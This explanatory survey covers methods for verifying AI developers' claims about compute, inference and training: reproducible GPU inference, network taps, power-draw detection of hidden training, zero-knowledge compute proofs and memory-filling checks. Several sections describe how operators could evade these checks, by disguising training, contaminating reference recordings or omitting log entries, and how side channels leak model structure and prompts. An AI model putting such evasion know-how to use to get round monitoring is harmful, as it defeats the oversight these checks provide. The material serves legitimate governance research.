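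*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya 2026) covers those other steps. Naci Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote the account of the Berkeley meeting. Cankaya first ran a model ten times on each of seven types of Nvidia chip, using standard software, and found no differences between runs on the same type. Results also matched between the H100 and H200. Changing the number of requests in a batch often changed the result, but changing the content of the other requests never did.

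The only real randomness came from certain programs for unpacking compressed weights. These programs let the cores add to a running total in whatever order they finished. One large model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, used such a program, so its results could not be reproduced exactly.

Cankaya then wrote an emulator to predict every bit of a model's calculations without a GPU. It reproduced the main parts of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, as they ran on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100 it also reproduced the entire model, for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. It failed in one case. For very short texts on the H100, Nvidia's software sometimes switched to a secret method, and the emulator got about 38% of the values in one step wrong.

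To reproduce an answer, the auditor needs to know:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the compressed form that the service uses
3. how the developer divided the model among its chips
4. the version of every relevant piece of software
5. the number of requests in the batch at each step

A rerun also needs the seed and the settings for random word choice. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. Servers that read some requests while writing answers to others must also record the text lengths.

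An auditor who has the same type of chip doesn't need an emulator unless they distrust that chip. The emulator can't yet check the largest models, which are mostly mixtures of experts. Cankaya has not yet emulated a mixture-of-experts model, but found that several gave identical results in repeated runs on real GPUs. The study covers only inference on Nvidia chips.

Exact matching makes the evidence easier to store. The developer can save a hash of a few numbers from near the end of the calculation, because almost any earlier change would alter those numbers. A hash wouldn't work if the auditor had to allow small differences, since even a tiny difference changes it completely. But exact matching also requires exact records. In one of Cankaya's tests, a major update to Nvidia's software changed the model's internal numbers by 1–5%. If an honest developer forgot to log an update like that,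 its answers would fail the check.

Cankaya suggests that the rounding could also expose extra work, because the other answers in a batch might change slightly if a developer secretly added a request to it. This seems useful but unreliable, since some batch sizes gave identical results and the effect disappeared when the model read texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's software would remove the effect entirely.

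### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the answers came from the wrong model. The chance that one randomly chosen answer is genuine is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them are all genuine is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The auditor's chance of finding at least one false answer is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the answers are false and the auditor checks 459, the chance of finding at least one false answer is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or 99%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the service, as long as the sample is a small part of it. For a service with 100 million answers a day, 459 checks would cover fewer than one in 200,000 of a day's answers.

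| Share of false answers | Checks for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | About 4.6 million |

This works well against a developer that saves money by serving a cheaper model to many customers, but it does little to protect a single customer whom someone targets with a few false answers.

The formula holds only if the check always detects a false answer. If it detected only half of them, the auditor would need 919 checks instead of 459. If a check also wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, 459 checks would produce four or five false alarms, so a single failure wouldn't be enough to accuse anyone. With exact matching, one failure is much stronger evidence, provided the records are right.

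The checks must also be independent. In a cost estimate, Cankaya calculates that checking 50 batches of 64 requests, or 3,200 requests in total, gives a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1% of its requests. That is right if the false records are scattered at random. If the developer misreports whole batches, the auditor has made only 50 independent checks, and the chance falls to about 5%. The auditor would do better to choose requests from as many different batches as possible.

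Checking those 3,200 requests in a day would take about three powerful CPUs, assuming the requests average 6,000 tokens and the model has 100 billion active weights. Cankaya expects emulation to need at least ten times as many, or about 30. With ten times as many requests and much longer texts, the estimate is 275 CPUs, or 2,750 after the same tenfold adjustment for emulation. The 2,750 figure is higher than the "tens to hundreds" in the body of the paper, but a large AI company or a government could still afford that many.

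### What if the developer leaves something out?

The auditor can sample only what is in the log. A developer that answered 1% of requests with another model could leave those requests out, and 459 checks would then find nothing wrong. Adding more checks would not help. The developer might also replace log entries once it knew which ones the auditor wanted.

FAR.AI's recap doesn't record what Anjay Friedman of RAND proposed in the AViD break-out session on secure logs. The closest public account is probably Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), a research note from the month before AViD in which Cankaya thanks Friedman for substantial contributions. A network tap is a device on a cable that copies whatever passes through. If every cable into and out of the data centre has one, the log no longer depends on the developer's servers.

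The taps don't have to show the auditor any private data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a scheme in which the auditor receives only signed hashes of the traffic, and the developer keeps the traffic. Later the auditor chooses some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The developer can't alter the data, because it would no longer match the hashes. A secure facility then reruns the calculation.

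*If you can't trust, then verify* puts this facility inside the data centre and has the auditor send in thousands of requests a day. The developer describes each record in general terms, so the auditor can search for particular kinds of work as well as choose records at random. Cankaya describes another version in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. The auditor doesn't have to trust the machine that does the rerunning, because a second tap lets in only the inputs and compares the machine's results with the developer's.

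Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion facility. Much more data travels between the chips inside, so taps there would probably have to be introduced gradually. Storage for the external traffic should be affordable. At four bytes per token, 100 million requests of 6,000 tokens take up 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Storage cost may matter less than customers' worry that the developer is keeping their conversations at all.

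Even a complete record of the traffic would not capture all the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a tap system in detail but does not cover undeclared chips. Training is a particular problem because it can go on for months using data already in the building. The taps would make it hard to send the finished model out over the network unnoticed, but the developer could carry it out on a disk or train it in a building the auditor didn't know about.

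## Can power draw reveal what a data centre is computing?

Taps on network cables could miss a training run that never sends anything out of the building, but the run would still use a lot of electricity. An analog sensor, which measures a physical quantity such as electric current from outside the chip, might detect the run.

*AViD Workshop 2026* gives two arguments for such sensors. The sensors provide only a coarse picture of what a data centre is doing, so they should reveal fewer commercial secrets. They also don't rely on accurate data from the operator's chips, which matters if the operator is a government that can tamper with the chips.

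### What training does to the current

A GPU draws some power whenever it is on and more when its transistors switch, so it draws little when idle. During inference, its arithmetic units are busy in prefill, when it processes the prompt. In decode, when it generates the reply, they are often waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

Training repeats a longer cycle. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples, much as it does in prefill. The backward pass calculates how to change each weight to reduce the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer update then applies the changes, which moves a lot of data but takes little arithmetic, so the current dips briefly. Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update. When thousands of chips train one model, they must also stop to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls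 together about once a second.

To record the current, researchers clamp a Rogowski coil around the GPU's power cable. The coil is a loop of wire that produces a voltage when the magnetic field around the cable changes. A digitizer records the voltage, and software measures how strongly it fluctuates at different frequencies. The coil doesn't respond to a steady current, so it shows patterns in the timing of the work but not the total energy used.

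### Recognising training from one cable

At AViD, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on using power draw to tell workloads apart. Kulp and Simone Gargiulo published results in September 2026 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They made 930 five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200. The recordings covered 17 open language models and 25 other conditions, including non-AI GPU jobs and an idle chip. A classifier trained on labelled examples sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

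The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. For each disguise, the classifier had examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power during the optimizer update raised the fourth rate to at least 98%.

The chip's built-in sensors work about as well as an external one if the verifier can trust their readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Its classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine types of GPU, in machines with up to eight GPUs, and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. But the operator's software collects these readings,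 so a dishonest operator could replay old ones, which is a stronger reason to use an external sensor than accuracy is.

### How much would the sensor give away?

Attackers have used the same physics to steal secrets. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues put a $3 sensor on a GPU's power cable and worked out the structure of the neural network the GPU was running. Xiao, Feng and colleagues did this from up to 6 metres away using the GPU's radio emissions, and identified the network's layers with 97.6% accuracy. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extracted a small network's weights with a probe right next to a small chip. They also detected some leakage from a language model one metre away, through glass. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering a model's output, and some of the meaning of users'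 prompts, from a small device's emissions.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to guess a text solely from which experts a mixture-of-experts model used for each token. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. They took the expert selections directly from the model. They suggest that power draw could also reveal these selections, but did not test this.

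The argument that analog sensors are coarse depends on how often they take a reading. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, which is not coarse. Their classifier did almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, but even those readings might contain secrets. By contrast, a 16-bit meter on a whole building, read twice a second, would produce only 32 bits a second. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the choice of experts carries up to 206 bits for each token, so such a meter could not record what thousands of users were writing. It might still show how long each training step took, which depends on model and batch size, and a competitor would probably like to know that.

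One compromise would be a sealed device that analyses the detailed signal on site and reports only alarms. Both sides would then have to trust the device.

### Learning only what is allowed

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needed examples of training, and preferably of disguised training too, but a verifier might not think of every disguise. In November, Kimpson (2026) reversed the approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what the GPU will do, the verifier records that work, and a detector flags anything that looks different.

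Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200. The permitted work was prefill, decode and idling. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million weights, about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, mostly measures of its frequencies.

The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the permitted windows into groups at random. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson scored a second set of permitted recordings and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded. The detector checks a new window every second, overlapping the previous one, and raises an alarm if three of the latest five score above the threshold.

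The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes in permitted inference. The detector found all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are very good results for a detector that had no examples of training, but the test was fairly easy. All 188 episodes used the same disguise. In 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began, so the delay is based on the other 141. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector, and left out the one that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. The margin was also thin, since the lowest score in the best-disguised run was 0.658 and the threshold was 0.629.

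An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared, so an inspector would still have to find out what the work was. When the GPU ran ordinary scientific calculations, which hadn't been declared, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training detected the best-disguised run, but misclassified every window of permitted prefill as training. The version trained without those examples classified nearly all the prefill correctly, but missed the run completely. The two studies processed their signals differently, which may partly explain these errors. Even so, the results suggest that 97% accuracy in one set-up may not carry over to another.

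### A bad reference recording

Kimpson's method depends on the reference, the recordings of permitted work. If the inspectors forget to record the GPU while it is idle, idling looks unfamiliar and sets off the alarm. In Kimpson's test, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. An alarm that goes off this often is useless, but the inspectors would notice at once and could add the missing recording.

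If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal. It raises no extra alarms on permitted work, so nobody has a reason to suspect it. Very little contamination can be enough. Kimpson had used 340 windows of permitted work to set the threshold, defined as the score that 5% of windows exceeded. Adding 18 windows of training, which made up 5% of the new total, raised the threshold to the level of the training scores, and the detector missed the best-disguised run entirely.

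An innocent mistake can also make the detector fail without warning. Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to teach the detector what was normal, but included it in those used to set the threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms on permitted work.

Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves and checking whether the detector flags it. This test would have exposed the mistake with idling, because the detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would have missed the problem with the 18 added windows, because the detector still caught over 99% of ordinary training and failed only on disguised training. The test runs therefore have to resemble whatever the operator might be hiding.

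This weakens the second argument for analog sensors. The operator can't falsify the current, but it runs the chips on which the inspectors record their reference. Kimpson recommends that inspectors make sure no training takes place during the recording, and that they record on several days, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar difficulty, because they have to establish that a template is genuine before they compare a weapon with it.

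### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

A rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour if it applied to each of 100,000 GPUs at a site. If each alarm took an inspector ten minutes to check, the site would need about 1,900 inspectors on duty at all times.

The estimate is very rough because it relies on a single alarm, which came during 8.35 hours of idling. There were no alarms during inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it, all decode, so this establishes little, as Kimpson's upper limits show.

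| Basis for the estimate | Alarms per GPU per hour | Alarms per hour for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| All permitted work, as observed | 0.11 | 11,000 |
| Idling, 95% upper limit | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| Decode, as observed | 0 | 0 |
| Decode, 95% upper limit | 6.3 | 630,000 |

A busy data centre spends much more time running inference than idling, so the last two rows are more relevant, and they are compatible with almost any workload.

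Combining the signals from many GPUs would help a great deal, because inspectors could ignore single alarms and respond only when many GPUs raised one together. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds. At 11,000 false alarms an hour, about 32 of the 100,000 GPUs would usually be in false alarm at any moment, give or take about 6. A hidden training run on 1,000 GPUs would raise the number to more than 1,000. Even at 630,000 false alarms an hour, the usual number would be 1,750, give or take about 40, so an extra 1,000 would be obvious.

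This assumes that the false alarms are independent. A heatwave or a software update could affect every chip at once. In Kimpson's data, the detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% the day after. If false alarms rose like that across a whole site, they could look like a large training run or conceal one.

Inspectors could also wait for an alarm to persist, since a large training run lasts for weeks and they don't need to detect it in three seconds. They could then rerun the GPU's logged work on a trusted machine to see whether it accounts for the current, and investigate in person only if it doesn't.

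### One meter for the building

A meter on the building's main supply would replace 100,000 clamps and also cover any undeclared chips on the same supply. It would record all the chips' signals mixed together, but this helps the verifier, because the power draw of chips that train together rises and falls at the same time. With 10,000 such chips, the shared pattern is 10,000 times as strong as one chip's, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only about 100-fold.

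In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether power draw can reveal AI training. The rhythm of training drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a tone as its frequency changes. When the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

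A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day. To reduce that number, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive windows. For each window they calculate *p*, the chance that permitted work would look at least as much like training, and convert it to a score of 1/(2√*p*). Permitted work scores 1 on average. They multiply the scores and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to one in 1,000, provided the windows are independent. In their set-up a window can score at most about 35, so two windows with that score are enough to raise an alarm, since 35 × 35 is 1,225.

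They tried eight kinds of disguise. With this rule, the method still caught 87% of runs within a day, even under the most effective disguise. In a small test with real training, using that disguise took 93% more computing power to reach the same result. A country in a hurry might accept that, but it would train much more slowly than an honest competitor with the same chips.

Some innocent work produces a similar power pattern. Large batches of inference can repeat regularly, and a GPU's power controller can make the GPU's current oscillate. Operators may also install equipment to smooth their power use to help the electricity grid, which would weaken the signal. The verifier would then have to put the meter between that equipment and the chips.

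Total energy is much less informative. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much hidden work an energy reading could rule out. On an A100, the energy per operation varied from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly because of the number format. Even if the verifier knew the format of the declared work, it could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. In a demonstration, they hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity while using no more energy than honest work could have.

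The limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, though no available method can reliably establish that speed. Under further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, it falls to 0.059. If that applied to every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre, the verifier could still miss the equivalent of 5,900 chips. This is only an indication, because Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a calculation for a whole building. Power draw seems much better suited to showing what kind of work the chips are doing than how much.

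### From one chip to a data centre

Tests on a single chip may, in one respect, understate how much power draw can reveal. A lone GPU never stops to exchange results with others, so the once-a-second rhythm in its power draw is very faint. On one busy A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm varied the draw by only a few watts.

In other respects the tests are much too easy. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models to customers whose requests change all the time, and each kind of work would have to be in the reference. Kimpson used one small model and did not test how the reference would grow. Kimpson also did not try one probe on several GPUs, so it is unclear how well the detector would work if neighbouring chips were running different work. The chips in a real data centre also differ in age, temperature and software.

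The simulations include the researchers' own versions of many of these complications. They based the training part on published measurements, but devised the inference part themselves and did not check that part against real recordings. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several GPUs with an external meter, but did not have the equipment. Data-centre operators have power measurements of whole buildings, but treat them as trade secrets.

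## Can claims about training be verified?

A power meter may show that a data centre is training a model, but an agreement might allow only some training, and the verifier would then have to check more specific claims. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, gives the example of a claim that a developer is training with agreed code and data. AI laws more often refer to the amount of computing power used in training.

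Claims about training are harder to check than the origin of an answer. An answer has one input and one output, and an auditor with the weights can reproduce it in seconds, while the largest training runs take weeks or months. Training is also stateful and often random, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. Stateful means that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an auditor checking step 500,000 needs the weights from the end of step 499,999.

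Most developers also train in stages. They pre-train a model on a large collection of text, then fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Each stage may use different data, software and chips. Developers keep the data secret, and the auditor has no approved weights to compare the final ones with, because even an honest developer can get different weights from two runs on the same data.

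### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The standard estimate for a language model is:

6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the weights. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass adds four. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about:

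6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models that may pose a systemic risk. This model would fall below it, but would reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. California's threshold of 10²⁶ is 16 times the total in the example. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the weights active for each token.

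The formula covers one successful run. Developers also use chips for failed runs, experiments and generating training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that goes into developing a model. Without an agreed rule, two honest developers could report very different totals for similar work.

### Retraining to settle a dispute

One way to check a training run is to repeat it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method for small companies that pay someone else to train a model. The method is "optimistic" because nobody checks the work unless the client suspects something.

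If that happens, an auditor trains the model again with the same data, settings and random seed. The trainer and the auditor each hash the weights at regular checkpoints and combine the hashes in pairs until one remains. If their final hashes match, so do all their checkpoints. Otherwise they work back through the pairs to find the last checkpoint they agree on. A judge then only has to repeat the training between that checkpoint and the next to find out who is wrong.

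This works only if honest training gives the same weights on both machines, but different types of GPU round differently. Srivastava and colleagues calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded the results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Some remain when a number is close to the point where rounding changes direction. With whole numbers, for example, the trainer's chip might get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor's gets 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. The trainer logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

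The trainer can't simply log every rounding decision for the auditor to copy, because copying can also cause errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who gets 1.9999 and copies that decision will end up with 1.

With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2 and for an image classifier with 23 million weights. An earlier method, which compared the weights at every step, would have needed more than 140 times as much storage.

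*Verde* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Gensyn AI and New York University, makes different types of hardware produce the same results by fixing the order in which they add numbers, so the trainer doesn't have to log its rounding. *OVIG* (2026) also takes an optimistic approach, but checks signals in the gradients, the numbers that determine how each step changes the weights.

Full retraining seems practical when the model is small and a client has a specific complaint. To retrain a frontier model, an auditor would need the developer's secret data and about as many chips as the developer used. An auditor who checked only a random sample of training steps would need far fewer chips.

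### Proving a running total

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group in Paris, has designed a system that combines random sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so the auditor never sees the data or the weights. At AViD, the Policy Lab and a group from the University of Birmingham discussed using such proofs to show how much computation a training run used. FAR.AI's recap gives no details of the Birmingham group's approach. The Policy Lab published its design 17 days after the workshop, on June 3.

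Proving every operation in a large training run is far beyond current methods. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one step of training an image classifier on 16 inputs. A common shortcut, described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), is to prove only a kind of fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that even this took about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, a million steps would take almost eight years on one chip.

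The Policy Lab's design works roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer at every step. Taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic, which makes it harder for the developer to invent records of a run that never took place.
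3. Once the developer can no longer change the hashes, the auditor picks a step and some random entries from it. The developer reruns the step from saved weights and proves that those entries are correct.
4. Each proof includes the total number of operations so far. If *F*(*t*) is the total after step *t*, the proof shows that *F*(*t*) equals *F*(*t* − 1) plus the operations in step *t*, and that it is no higher than the limit the developer declared at the start.

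Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 16 million tokens per step. Each step adds about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations to the total, which reaches 6.3 × 10²⁴ after 937,500 steps. If the declared limit were 10²⁵ operations, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof after about step 1,490,000.

If 1% of entries were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. An error in one entry in a million would almost always go unnoticed. Missing such a rare error seems acceptable when verifying a limit on compute, because a large amount of undeclared work would probably change many more entries.

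Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Mauricio Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated that zero-knowledge proofs of training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. The newer estimate is lower mostly because Peigné-Lefebvre's system proves only a small sample of the calculations.

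The largest part of the estimated cost is making training produce exactly the same bits every time. This added 1.6–8.2% when eight H100s trained a model with 7 billion weights. But the cost estimate is based on Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. Large runs often split each layer's calculations among several chips, and making those calculations reproducible with current software would cut the bandwidth between the chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss.

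The system is still a design, with thirteen open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has demonstrated. They presumably mean a proof that uses a GPU's ordinary arithmetic, because they also cite earlier systems that used whole numbers to prove backward passes for larger models. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

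The design covers only pre-training in a single data centre, and only for models that use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, so it could not check the full training of many current models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable prototype would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and estimate six to ten years for specially designed chips.

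In 2026 Wang received a grant of about $8,000 a month to continue the theoretical work. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) identifies the project's most likely failure as finding no protocol that is both secure and efficient enough to use. Even a successful proof would count only the operations in the declared run.

### Proving the result instead

A developer can also prove that the finished model is close to the mathematical optimum, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues show in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025). The computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The method makes sense only for much simpler models, since nobody knows the optimum for a large language model.

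*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way for a developer to commit to a language model's weights and prove the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given set of texts. The paper measures the computing resources needed for individual operations and uses them to estimate the total for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. The proof can't show how much compute the developer used to train the model, because a low loss might come from more compute, better data or a better method.

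An agreement could limit the loss itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements until developers can better understand and monitor AI. Perplexity is a way of expressing the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that such a limit would help, but less than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. A proof of the loss would not prevent that gaming, and it would cover only the models the developer submitted.

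### Filling the memory

If an agreement forbids training altogether, the verifier can try to make it impossible instead of measuring it. At AViD, Baker, of RAND, outlined a proposal that relies on training needing much more memory than inference. The verifier fills most of a machine's memory with random data and keeps asking questions about the data. A machine that has overwritten the data to make room for training can't answer in time.

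In a common set-up, training needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for two running averages that the optimizer uses

A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough for the training state of a model with 40 billion parameters. If the verifier fills 560 GB with random data, the remaining 80 GB can hold the training state of a model with only 5 billion parameters. Inference may need only 2 bytes per parameter, so the same 80 GB could hold a 40-billion-parameter model for inference. These model sizes are upper limits, because training and inference also need working space.

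To check the memory, the verifier could send a new random number and ask for a hash of that number together with all 560 GB. The machine can't compute the hash in advance, and it can't save space by compressing the data, because random data doesn't compress.

The machine might, however, keep the data elsewhere and fetch it when the question arrives, so the deadline has to be too short to allow that. Eight H100s can together read about 27 terabytes a second from their own memory, so reading 560 GB takes them about 21 milliseconds. Fetching the same data over eight fast network links, at 50 GB a second each, would take 1.4 seconds. Fetching it from the server's main memory would be only slightly faster, and fetching it from disk would be slower. In principle, a machine that kept all the data elsewhere would therefore miss a half-second deadline. One that kept only a tenth of it elsewhere could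 fetch that part in about 0.14 seconds, so the deadline would have to be tighter to detect this. Calculating the hash also takes time, which the verifier would have to measure.

The scheme also assumes the verifier knows how much fast memory the machine has. If the owner has added memory without declaring it, the random data will leave more free space than the verifier thinks.

*AViD Workshop 2026* presents Baker's proposal as a way to avoid retrofitting or replacing data-centre hardware, which would take time, cost money and raise security concerns. The proposal uses memory already in the machines, and the questions and answers can travel over the existing network. The verifier needs its own computer and an accurate clock, but no new chips inside the servers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by contrast, describes a scheme that needs new verification hardware in data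 centres.

The server can't use the filled memory for its customers, so it will probably handle fewer conversations at once. The limit also applies to each server separately, while large training runs normally spread a model over many servers. A thousand servers with 80 GB free on each together have 80 terabytes, enough for the training state of a model with 5 trillion parameters. In a large data centre, the verifier would therefore also need to limit traffic between servers or clear their memory often.

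For the second option, Baker's proposal includes cryptographic proofs of erasure. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the whole memory and asks for a hash of it. A correct answer means the machine has overwritten its previous contents, and the owner can then reload approved software and weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, which would destroy a newly trained version before the developer could copy it to the machines that serve users. The post's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked under these conditions, unless AI greatly sped up the research.

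Wiping servers every few minutes seems far from feasible. In an early test by Amodo, provably wiping one rack of servers reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Keeping disks out of the racks might solve much of that problem.

### Auditing a company's compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, proposed a more conventional check, in which companies would regularly report how they used their computing power and outside auditors would verify the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any agreement to slow AI needs these verified reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but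 dropped the idea.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the details. A company would record all its GPU time in a database, with the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. The other entries would depend on the work:

| Type of work | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, and any other jobs it started |
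| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, and whether the company trains on the conversation |
| Using models inside the company | Model, number of tokens, and any AI research jobs they launched |
| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, and the work it monitors |

The company would also keep transcripts, except where it had agreed not to retain the data. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI systems and staff would then decide which work improves AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they admit they can't define this precisely.

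The company would publish the result about every two weeks. In one example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, and another 2% to serving customers whose conversations feed back into training. Safety filters and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle.

Lifland says auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no others. Ruling out other chips requires a reliable inventory. To check how the visible chips are used, an auditor would randomly select perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be selected, and the company would describe each one. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the share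 was 1%, the chance would be only 26%. The auditors would also have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work.

The published report would include the chip conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditors could not resolve and an estimate of the error. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it in a document that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety plans that California requires, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated law. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully themselves.

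Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. The 6% figure is their estimate for a proposed system, so it is much weaker evidence than an error rate from real audits would be.

An error of 6% would still matter. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%, nearly a third more. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about a month. Verifiers could probably use the disclosures to confirm a large cut in research, but not to rule out a single training run of that size.

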